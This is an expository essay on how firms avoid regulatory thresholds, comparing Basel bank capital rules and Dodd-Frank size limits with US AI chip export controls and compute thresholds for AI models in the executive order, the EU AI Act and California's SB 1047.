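Later evidence supported the worry about banks' estimates. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, used German loan records to compare loans under the new models with loans still under the old weights. Actual default rates on the modelled loans were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted. Banks also charged more interest on those loans, which suggests their lending staff knew about the extra risk. In the example above, understating the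 risk by half a point saves $1.82 of capital on every $100.

*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche, 2014) covers 115 banks in 21 countries. Average risk weights fell after supervisors approved a bank's models, and they fell more at weakly capitalised banks. This is weaker evidence of gaming than the German study's, because Basel II was meant to lower capital requirements for banks with safe loans, so a fall in the average alone could reflect either good measurement or manipulation.

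### Simple limits over complex rules

After the financial crisis, the Committee kept the models and added simple limits. Basel III, agreed in 2010, introduced a leverage ratio, which requires Tier 1 capital (mostly shareholders' money) of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, with no risk weights. But Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England complained in an American Banker interview, *U.K.'s Haldane*, that Basel III had made little progress on the weights themselves, and he suggested putting explicit floors under banks' models. In 2017 the Committee adopted an output floor, which prevents a bank's own models from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from the regulators' standard method.

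A bank with $1,000 billion of assets shows how these limits work together. Its Tier 1 minimum is 6% of risk-weighted assets, before the extra buffers that regulators add. Suppose the standard method gives an average risk weight of 80%, the bank's models give 60%, and its staff then adjust the models until they give 40%.

| Requirement | Calculation | Tier 1 capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models, before adjustment | 6% of $600bn | $36.0bn |
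| Models, after adjustment | 6% of $400bn | $24.0bn |
| Leverage ratio | 3% of $1,000bn | $30.0bn |
| Output floor | 6% of $580bn | $34.8bn |

The highest requirement applies. If models alone set the requirement, the adjustment saves $12 billion. The leverage ratio cuts that saving to $6 billion, and the output floor cuts it to $1.2 billion. Neither limit requires a supervisor to find out what the staff did to the models. A crude second measure can therefore make gaming the first much less profitable, which is useful wherever a regulator cannot easily check the figures a company reports. Similarly, BIS added performance density to its chip rule because TPP alone left chipmakers room to redesign their chips around the limit.

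Simple limits also have side effects. The leverage ratio treats a government bond like a risky company loan, so a bank held back by it can earn more by moving into riskier assets. Using data on European banks, Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang (2017) estimated in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability* that risk-weighted assets would rise by 1.5 to 2 percentage points as a share of total assets, and that the extra capital would more than offset the added risk. Banks can also shrink temporarily to improve their ratio. Benjamin Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, found that non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from one US short-term lending market at the end of each quarter, when their leverage ratios were due to be measured.

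A backstop can also be set high enough to become the main constraint. This happened to some of the largest US banks after the United States set its leverage requirement at 5% for the largest banking groups and 6% for their insured banks. RegReport's *Banking agencies ease leverage capital requirements for largest banks* (2025) describes a rule that capped the extra requirement for the insured banks at 1 percentage point above the basic 3%. Regulators wanted the requirement to act as a backstop again and to stop discouraging low-risk business.

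Kane (2011), in *Loose Ends in Capital Regulation*, doubted that any of this would end the cycle. He described Basel I as the original rule, securitisation as the way banks avoided it, and Basel II and III as the re-regulation that would prompt more avoidance. He pointed out that banks can overstate their capital as well as understate their risk. This is a fair objection to the leverage ratio, which uses the same accounting figure for capital as the complex rules do.

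### The dog and the frisbee

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) is the best-known case for simpler bank rules. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators facing an uncertain world should also rely more on simple rules.

The Basel I text was 30 pages long, Basel II 347 and Basel III 616. Over the same period, the number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its capital went from single figures to several million. Haldane and Madouros also found that the quarterly returns US banking groups filed with the Federal Reserve grew from 547 spreadsheet columns in 1986 to 2,271 in 2011.

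They then tested whether the added detail had helped. For about 100 large banks around the world, they compared how well different capital measures at the end of 2006 predicted failure in the crisis that followed. A low leverage ratio was a statistically significant predictor, while the Basel risk-weighted ratio was not. In a separate test on US banks, models with many indicators fitted past failures better, but simple ones often predicted new failures better when there was little data. A complicated model has more numbers to estimate, so with few cases it partly fits chance patterns in the past data.

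A hundred banks in a single crisis is a small sample. A more serious problem is that the leverage ratio might predict less well once it became the main rule. Most of these banks faced no binding leverage limit in 2006, so few had tried to game that ratio, though they had worked on their risk-weighted ratios for years. The Basel Committee raised the related problem of risk-taking in *The Regulatory Framework* (2013). It agreed that complexity had costs and made banks hard to compare, but it defended risk weights because a measure that ignores risk rewards banks for taking more of it. The experience of Basel I supports the Committee on this point.

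The strongest later evidence favours combining a few different measures. *The More the Merrier?*, a Bank of England paper by Marcus Buckmann and colleagues (2021), applied simple pass-or-fail limits to figures for global banks from 2005 and 2006. A leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding together raised fewer false alarms than any one of them alone when the limits were set to catch a given high share of the banks that later failed. This result gives no support to hundreds of pages of refinements to one measure.

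### Measuring the complexity of bank rules

In *The Language of Rules* (2019), Zahid Amadxarif and colleagues analysed nearly all the British rules on banks' financial soundness before and after the post-crisis reforms. The text grew from almost 400,000 words in 2007 to over 720,000 in 2017. But the difficulty was concentrated in a fairly small core of provisions, where a reader has to follow long chains of cross-references, so page counts cannot show whether a rule is hard to use. This is the connection problem that Ruhl and Salzman described with their arithmetic examples. It suggests that simplifying a small part of the rulebook could help more than trimming all of it.

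In *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (2020), Jean-Edouard Colliard and Co-Pierre Georg treated a rule as a computer program that takes in a bank's balance sheet and returns a decision. They measured its complexity by counting its operations and the pieces of information it uses, as software engineers do for code. They applied the method to Basel I and proposed experiments in which people work through rules, to check whether the measures match how hard people find them. A shorter rule was not always simpler, because brief wording can depend on concepts defined elsewhere. Rules for AI chips also consist largely of calculations and conditions, so the method would suit them better than it would a broad legal standard.

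### Capital reform in 2026

By late 2026 the United States had still not adopted the 2017 Basel text. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that a 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by 16% at the affected banks, and that a softer 2024 version would have raised them by 9% at the largest banks. Banks lobbied hard against the first version, and regulators completed neither. In March 2026 regulators issued what the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) calls a second full attempt.

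According to Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*, large banks currently calculate their capital by two methods and apply the higher result. Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026) reports that under the new proposal, banks with at least $700 billion in assets would use a single approach built on standardised methods. A second calculation is less necessary when the first no longer depends on a bank's own credit models, so this could be a real simplification.

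Regulators are loosening the requirements at the same time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements*, recent rules, some final and some still proposed, would together lower the Tier 1 capital that banks must hold. The cut would range from 5.6% for some types of bank to 7.9% for others. That makes it hard to tell how much of the industry's support is for simplicity. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Federal Reserve's board also gave final approval, by 6–1, to averaging two years of results from its annual stress tests, which estimate banks' losses in an imagined recession. An investor newsletter, Gayed's *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026), reports that the board scheduled its vote on the main capital rules for 10 December 2026.

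Other countries have moved at different speeds. The European Union applied most of the 2017 text from January 2025, with a long phase-in for the output floor, but postponed the part on trading to January 2027. Britain chose January 2027 for most of its version. Each government has watched the others because banks complain when foreign competitors face lighter rules.

### What size thresholds did to banks

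Bank rules also use thresholds based on total assets, which are the closest parallel to compute thresholds for AI models. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the crisis, imposed extra duties at $10 billion, including annual stress tests, and much stricter supervision at $50 billion. Christa Bouwman, Shuting Hu and Shane Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, found that banks just below these thresholds held back their growth.

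Adam Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used the bunching to estimate the cost of the rules. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), they reasoned that a bank gives up profitable growth to stay below a threshold only if crossing it would cost more, so the size of the cluster shows how expensive banks think the rules are. The estimated costs were substantial but well below the figures banks reported. Regulators could use the same method to check complaints about the cost of other thresholds, provided they can see how close each company is to the threshold. That is harder with AI developers, who often keep their training compute secret, than with banks, which publish their total assets. Avoidance may also be cheaper for a developer, because shrinking a training run by a tenth probably costs it less than a bank loses by turning away customers.

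In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion. It also raised the threshold for the stress tests that banks run themselves from $10 billion to $250 billion. These changes relieved many medium-sized banks of costs that were large for their size. The relief also applied to Silicon Valley Bank, whose parent company grew from $71 billion of assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. The bank failed in March 2023. A Federal Reserve review concluded that under the earlier rules the company would have been about 17% short of the required liquid assets that February. The higher threshold therefore likely removed one warning, but the review also blamed the bank's managers and its supervisors, so the failure doesn't show that the threshold was the cause.

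Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in December 2026 that some dollar thresholds had gone unchanged for four decades. EconoTimes reports that the Fed is drafting a proposal to adjust them every five years. Banks had asked for this kind of change and wanted the thresholds tied to economic growth, according to Bautzer (2026), *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*. Five years is a reasonable interval for banks. If the economy grows by 5% a year in cash terms, a fixed threshold is about 22% too low after five years. Heim and Koessler report that training compute grows fourfold each year, which would make it about a thousand times larger over the same period.

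## The first chip rule and its first repair, October 2022 to October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote its first rule on AI chips after a year, whereas bank supervisors took 29 years to close the 364-day loophole. Nvidia still had time in that year to design two chips around the rule and sell them in China.

### Two limits at once

BIS released the rule on 7 October 2022, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later. They covered only chips that met both a processing limit and an interconnect limit. The processing limit was a score of 4,800 on an early version of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its numbers. The interconnect limit was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more with other chips. According to ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), that rate was the total for all the chip's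 inputs and outputs in both directions, except its links to working memory.

Requiring both limits makes sense if the worry is large clusters. In a big training run, thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and exchange results before continuing. A fast chip with slow connections spends more time waiting, so it is less useful for training a large model but still good for jobs that need only one chip or a few.

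Sellers needed a licence to ship a covered chip to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* lists only three exceptions, one of them for replacement parts. The rule also covered computers containing such chips, and many chips that foreign factories made with American technology.

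BIS also created a much lower tier for chips going to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* gives its limits as 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s. Reaching either limit was enough, so slowing a fast chip's connections would not have taken it out of the rule, as it did in the main tier.

As a backstop, the rule also required exporters to get a licence for many otherwise uncontrolled items if they knew the items were going into a supercomputer in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system able to perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a room 35 feet long, wide and high. Reaching either speed would take about 10,300 of Nvidia's A100 chips. One commenter told BIS that a Chinese buyer could install a smaller system and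 quietly upgrade it later with parts from someone else. BIS replied that it expected exporters only to act on what they learned in the normal course of business, not to collect statements from every computer user in China.

### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia's two best data-centre chips at the time, the A100 and the newer H100, met both limits. In November 2022 Nvidia confirmed that it was selling a version of the A100 for China, the A800, and in March 2023 it did the same for the H100 with the H800. These are the figures in Nvidia's specifications for the server versions:

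| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| Multiplied by 16 bits | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,824 | 15,824 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| Licence needed for China under the 2022 limits | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Each chip's connection to its host computer adds another 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800. This brings the totals to 464 and 528 GB/s, both under 600.

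Training took longer with the slower links. Suppose an H100 spends 80 milliseconds of each training step calculating and 20 milliseconds waiting for data from other chips. At 400 GB/s instead of 900, the wait grows to 45 milliseconds and the whole step from 100 to 125. A buyer could make up most of the lost time by using about a quarter more chips, and the rule did not limit how many a company could buy. The slower links also affected only communication inside a server, which typically held eight chips. Servers exchange data with each other over a separate network at roughly a tenth of the speed, and Nvidia did not have to change that network.

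Estimates from the time are consistent with this. Reuters reported in May 2023 that the H800 might take 10% to 30% longer than the H100 on some AI tasks. It also reported that the Chinese company Tencent expected H800 systems to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four.

Nvidia broke no rule and hid nothing, so this was avoidance rather than evasion. BIS concluded that the H800 was not poorly connected in a way that mattered, which weakens the argument that the rule was working as written because BIS had chosen to leave poorly connected chips on sale. The interconnect limit was a reasonable idea, but BIS set the threshold in the wrong place, and Nvidia could find it in the published text.

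### What BIS measured from October 2023

BIS removed the interconnect limit, which left exporters with one fewer figure to check. Removing it was enough to catch both Chinese versions, the A800 and H800, because they had the same processing figures as the originals.

BIS then tightened the definition of processing speed, after commenters complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for an "operation". The new text counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims, and ignores gains from sparsity, a shortcut in which a chip skips zeros. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's version requires at least two zeros in every group of four numbers. This can double the advertised speed, so the same chip could have had a TPP of 2,500 or 5,000,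 on either side of the limit, depending on which figure the seller used.

The bigger addition was performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic. In its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security described density as a way "to preempt future workarounds". It wanted to stop buyers from using a larger number of smaller chips to match a restricted one.

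A limit on TPP alone would have encouraged designers to split a powerful chip into several weaker ones. For example, a designer could divide the H100's 15,824 TPP among four chips of 3,956 each, all below the 4,800 limit. Together they would do the same work on the same 814 square millimetres of silicon. Density stays at 19.4 however the designer divides the chip, so a density limit would still catch all four.

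BIS combined the two measures into tiers. For data-centre chips going to China, the outcome was as follows:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Free | Free | Notice | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Free | Notice | Notice | Licence |
| 4,800 or more | Licence | Licence | Licence | Licence |

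"Licence" meant that the seller needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. "Notice" meant that the seller had to tell BIS in advance and wait to see whether it objected.

The A800's TPP of 4,992 is enough by itself to put the chip in the licence tier. Its logic covers 826 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.04, so it would also have failed the density test if Nvidia had cut its speed slightly. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 815 square millimetres. Its TPP is 2,000 and its density about 2.5, so sellers could export it freely.

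To stay in the free zone, a designer has to spread the work over more silicon. A chip with a TPP just below 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of logic to keep its density under 3.2, which is close to the size of the largest single chip factories can print. Replacing one H100 would take seven such chips, with about six times as much logic in total. They would cost more and use more electricity, but a determined buyer could still use them.

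Density does not count below a TPP of 1,600. Someone could in theory divide an H100 into ten dense chips of about 1,580 each, and the rule would cover none of them. However, CSET points out that the limits apply to a whole circuit board, so ten such chips on one board would count as one product with a TPP of 15,800. The designer would have to put them on separate boards, though the rule set no limit on how fast those boards could exchange data.

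### An exception for each repair

According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but that limit alone would have caught many gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips such as the V100. The performance density test let the V100 through but did not help exempt new gaming chips, because manufacturers make those with the same advanced processes as AI chips.

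Nvidia's RTX 4080, a graphics card for gamers, performs about 195 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a 379-square-millimetre chip. This gives it a TPP of about 3,100 and a density of about 8.2, which would have put it in the same licence tier as the H100. To avoid catching more and more consumer products as they improved, BIS exempted any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker had not designed or marketed for data centres.

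CSET expected officials to judge whether a chip counts as a data-centre chip from its features, such as a high-bandwidth socket, and from its maker's press releases and datasheets. The exemption therefore depends partly on how a company describes its product, and an AI developer can still put a gaming card in a server. BIS was evidently not satisfied with the wording, because in the same rule it asked the public how to define such chips more precisely.

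The exemption stopped at 4,800 because the fastest gaming chips could be useful for AI. The RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,300. A ban would have cut off Chinese gamers, and a full exemption would have let anyone buy the card in bulk, so BIS put it in the notice tier along with the less powerful data-centre chips.

The notice worked through a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing. A seller with a written purchase order from a customer in China notified BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies had 25 calendar days to review the notice. If they objected, the seller needed a licence. Otherwise, the seller received a confirmation number and could ship that order without further notices. No one could use the exception to supply a military user. BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, compared with about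 200 extra licence applications from the new rule.

A notice requirement gives the regulator information about products close to the line before it has to decide whether to ban them, as the US Treasury's disclosure rules for tax shelters did. But the chip notice requirement covered only products inside the notice tier, so a company could avoid it by redesigning again. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for the Chinese market, with about 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090. Its TPP is about 4,700, so it needed neither a licence nor a notice.

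BIS made similar exceptions when it extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It was worried that buyers in third countries were passing chips on to China. To spare ordinary customers in the newly covered countries, it presumed that it would approve sales to them unless their ultimate parent company was in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also issued a temporary general licence, valid until the end of 2025, so that firms could keep assembling and testing controlled chips in those countries for use elsewhere.

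BIS's most unusual idea was one it only floated, asking for proposals for chips that could work together at full speed in a set of, for example, 256, but could exchange data with anything outside the set at no more than 1 GB/s. Each chip would carry a secret key in tamper-proof hardware to prove that it belonged to the set. BIS could then exempt such products, because they would be good for small and medium training runs but useless for the largest. This would apply the interconnect limit at the edge of a cluster instead of to each chip. The limit would have been much harder to design around, since a buyer could not make up for slow outside connections by adding sets, but the hardware did not yet exist as a product.

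### From a catch-all to a list

The US control list gives each kind of product a classification number. The October 2022 rule created one number for chips over its performance limits and another for computers containing them. But some products already had a different number. A server with encryption features, for example, could be classified as encryption equipment. The rule therefore also covered anything "identified elsewhere" on the list that met or exceeded the same limits.

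Exporters found this unworkable because their inventory and shipping systems use the classification number to determine what needs a licence. Two servers could share a number even though only one needed a licence to go to China, and the systems could not distinguish them. Several companies asked for an explicit list instead. BIS agreed and named nine existing entries that could contain such products. It added a ".z" paragraph to each for items that reached the limits, and required exporters to put that mark on their customs filings. Exporters of physical goods also had to put the classification on the invoice, so that foreign factories would know what they had received.

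The list made products easier to check but the regulations longer. Dozens of other provisions referred to those nine entries, and BIS had to amend licence exceptions for encryption products, sanctions on luxury goods for Russia and an entry on spacecraft parts, mostly to keep their scope unchanged. This resembles the arithmetic problem Ruhl and Salzman describe, in which one answer changes other answers. The list was probably still worthwhile, because exporters check classifications every day and BIS had to make the amendments only once. But it covers only what BIS thought of, so a product under a tenth entry would escape unless officials added that entry.

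BIS also refused some requests to narrow the rule. One commenter wanted to exclude any computer with only one controlled chip, provided the maker had not installed it to get around the licence requirement. BIS declined because sellers could then have shipped controlled chips inside ordinary computers. But it confirmed that the rule did not cover routers, network switches or specialised machines such as DNA sequencers, whatever chips they contained.

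Several of the other changes fixed mistakes. The 2022 text had accidentally required licences for certain computer technology going to every country except Canada. It had also controlled the know-how for using a circuit board more strictly than the know-how for using the chip on it. The repair introduced a new mistake. BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the interconnect limit, but the new entry for chips has no such limit.

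### What the year's delay cost

BIS spent part of the year consulting its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, on the new limits. It had moved too quickly in 2022 to do much of this. The consultation probably led to a better definition of TPP, but Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 while it went on.

Nobody published a count of the chips that reached China in that time. The best public indication is an August 2023 Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. If all 100,000 had arrived and run at full speed, they would have performed 10^25 FLOP, the threshold the EU later adopted, in about four days. Real training is much slower, but this was enough hardware to train models above that threshold.

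The licence figures also suggest that companies avoided the rule. BIS had predicted that the 2022 rule would add about 1,700 licence applications a year, and it reported in October 2023 that the actual number was lower. Companies that can sell an unrestricted version have little reason to apply for a licence that BIS will probably refuse. But some sellers may have left the market, so the low number does not prove that avoidance was the main cause.

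Delay does more harm when chips improve quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip on sale is about 60% faster after a year. Buyers in China saw a larger jump from the A800 to the H800, which performs more than three times as many operations per second.

Some people thought such sales were good for the United States. Commenters told BIS that American companies often reinvested their revenue from China in research, and that controls were already helping Chinese suppliers. BIS accepted that its rules might create openings for Chinese firms. By this reasoning, a year of A800 sales also kept Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. But the chips last for years, so buyers could use them while developing replacements. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on their stockpiles after October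 2023, and it called the effect on China's military use of AI an open question.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, which was close to the best American models of the time, on 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek's engineers deserve much of the credit, and they might have managed with weaker chips. But V3 makes it hard to argue that the H800's slower links kept it from being useful for advanced training.

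The US government did shorten the next delay. BIS had given companies 30 days before the October 2023 limits took effect, enough time for a last round of shipments. Within a week of the announcement, the government told Nvidia that the limits applied immediately to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800. That December the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit in a way that enabled AI, she would restrict it the next day. By then Nvidia was preparing the H20, a data-centre chip for China that fell just under the new limits.

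## Compute thresholds for AI models, October 2023 to January 2025

On 30 October 2023, thirteen days after BIS released its revised chip rule, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained the first American compute threshold for AI models. The EU and California soon wrote their own. None of these thresholds had much practical effect before January 2025, so critics had little behaviour to observe and looked for gaps in the wording instead.

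### The first texts

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to define which models companies had to report and to keep the definition up to date. Until the department did so, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained on "primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA sequences.

Heim and Koessler were unsure whether the biological limit made sense. Specialised biology tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general models, so many more people can build them, and there is little research on how compute relates to capability in that field. The lower limit also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A developer could use 10^25 operations to train on data that was 40% biological and still face only the 10^26 limit, even though the biological part alone used forty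 times the lower limit.

The order also covered any cluster in a single data centre that could perform 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips counting 16-bit operations, but only about 50,000 counting 8-bit ones, and the order did not specify which to count. BIS had just solved this problem for chips by multiplying speed by bit length. A separate clause told Commerce to make American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers, but only if the run exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the 10^20 limit. Nvidia had escaped the first chip rule because it covered only chips that exceeded two limits at once. A cloud customer could have escaped this clause in the same way, since a cluster 10% below the limit needs only 13 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

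The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, set a cumulative threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, the total includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on selected data) and generating synthetic data, if the developer does these before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

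Crossing the EU threshold of 10^25 creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using other criteria, such as its number of users. The EU therefore had a broader standard to fall back on, as tax authorities have the economic substance doctrine in addition to their detailed rules. The American order had no such standard. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models that appeared to exceed the EU threshold and none known to exceed the American one.

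### SB 1047 from draft to draft

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have imposed heavier duties than the executive order, requiring developers of covered models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists nine amended versions between 20 March and 19 August 2024, and several of them changed which models the bill covered.

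| Version | New models covered | Fine-tuned models treated as new |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | None |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 and over $100m | Fine-tuned with over 25% of the original compute |
| Early July | Over 10^26 and over $100m | Covered models fine-tuned with 3 × 10^25 or more |
| Final | Over 10^26 and over $100m | The same, if the fine-tuning cost over $10m |

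The March version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", so a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2025 would have failed that test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the drafters had left the phrase in by mistake. They removed it in April.

The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) also covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This was meant to account for future improvements in algorithms. If a new method let a company get the same results with a tenth of the compute, the bill would still have applied.

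The performance test would also have covered cheaper models each year. If the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold each year, matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^24 operations after three years. Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and report that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At those rates, a model matching the 2024 standard would cost about $1 million in 2027, which many universities and start-ups could afford. Developers would also have had to predict benchmark scores before training, which is much harder than estimating compute.

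In June the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replaced the performance test with a cost test. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) now covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average market prices. Because the test used market prices, a company with its own data centre could not avoid the rule by claiming low internal costs. Wiener said he wanted to focus on "well-resourced developers", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change severely weakened the bill.

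The cost test drifted the opposite way from the performance test. The law firm Foley (2024) put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million, so the two limits started close together. But if prices halve every 2.1 years, $100 million buys ten times as much computing after seven years, which would have raised the effective threshold to about 10^27 without an amendment. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the compute figure but, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech noted, not the dollar figure. Lowering the compute figure would have had little effect while the cost test excluded the same models, so in practice the agency could only have narrowed the bill's coverage.

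SB 1047's fine-tuning rule took three attempts. The bill gave the original developer duties for modified copies of its model, which worried companies that publish their models for anyone to change. The June draft removed those duties if somebody else used more than 25% of the original compute to modify the model. A percentage gives odd results for large models, because another company could use 2 × 10^26 operations to modify a 10^27 model, which is only 20%, and leave the original developer responsible. The June text also did not settle whether a heavily modified model was itself covered. By early July, according to an analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee, a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations had replaced the percentage, and a model fine-tuned beyond it counted as covered in its own right. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists what it calls a permanent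 fine-tuning threshold among Wiener's August changes.

The text that the California Legislature passed in late August still had a gap. It counted a fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The drafters had probably copied the cost clause from the definition of a covered model. A court might have read the clause sensibly, but the gap mattered because cheap modification was one of the main dangers the bill addressed.

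Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He questioned whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and the number of computations used to develop it, and warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The performance test would have addressed part of this objection, but Wiener had removed it to reassure smaller companies.

### The reporting rule that BIS proposed

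Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ran a pilot survey of developers early in 2024 and proposed a permanent system that September. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about safety tests, cybersecurity and ownership of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

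The proposal also covered clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. It raised the minimum speed of the connections between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and excluded gains from sparsity, the shortcut that had caused trouble in the chip rule. BIS thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the proposal's limits, so the burden was small, but the government would learn about the plans of only those few companies.

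This time BIS asked for public comments before putting its rule into force, and it had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Defense Production Act, the older law behind the reports, remained in force, but there was no longer any instruction to collect them. The slower procedure probably gave BIS a chance to correct mistakes, but it also left the new president with no regulation to repeal.

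### Four techniques that save training compute

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote the fullest catalogue of possible loopholes in these thresholds. They examined four techniques and proposed a correction for each.

The first loophole is fine-tuning. A developer could train a model to just below the threshold, then fine-tune it in a second large run that was also below the threshold. The EU's cumulative test would probably count both runs, but the American order did not address the question. SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already above 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because developers fine-tune constantly and usually with very little compute. The website Hugging Face hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama family of models.

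Pistillo and Villalobos derived the 15% figure from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 DeepMind study often called the Chinchilla paper, which found that a model's loss is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. They estimated random variation in the loss at about 1%, so a developer needs a fall of about 2% to be confident that the model has improved. Since 0.98^(−1/0.15) is about 1.144, this takes about 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%.

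The second technique is reuse of an existing model. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Two similar methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, use previously trained models to speed up a new model's learning. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, DistilBERT is 40% smaller, and MiniMA used a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. In one experiment, a kickstarted model caught up with a conventional one in about a tenth of the training steps. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated overall savings of up to tenfold.

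The third is model expansion. A developer takes a trained model, adds untrained parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and continues training the larger version. Starting from a partly trained model reduced training compute by 20% to 76% in published experiments, depending on the method.

The fourth is extra inference, the computing a model does each time it answers a request. A developer can have a model trained with less compute write many answers and pick the best, or reason for longer. How much inference is normal depends on the model's size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or part of a word. A rule of thumb from the Chinchilla paper is to train a model with N parameters on about 20N tokens, which takes about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. A model trained with 10^24 operations would therefore have about 90 billion parameters. Generating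 a token takes about two operations per parameter, or roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for this model.

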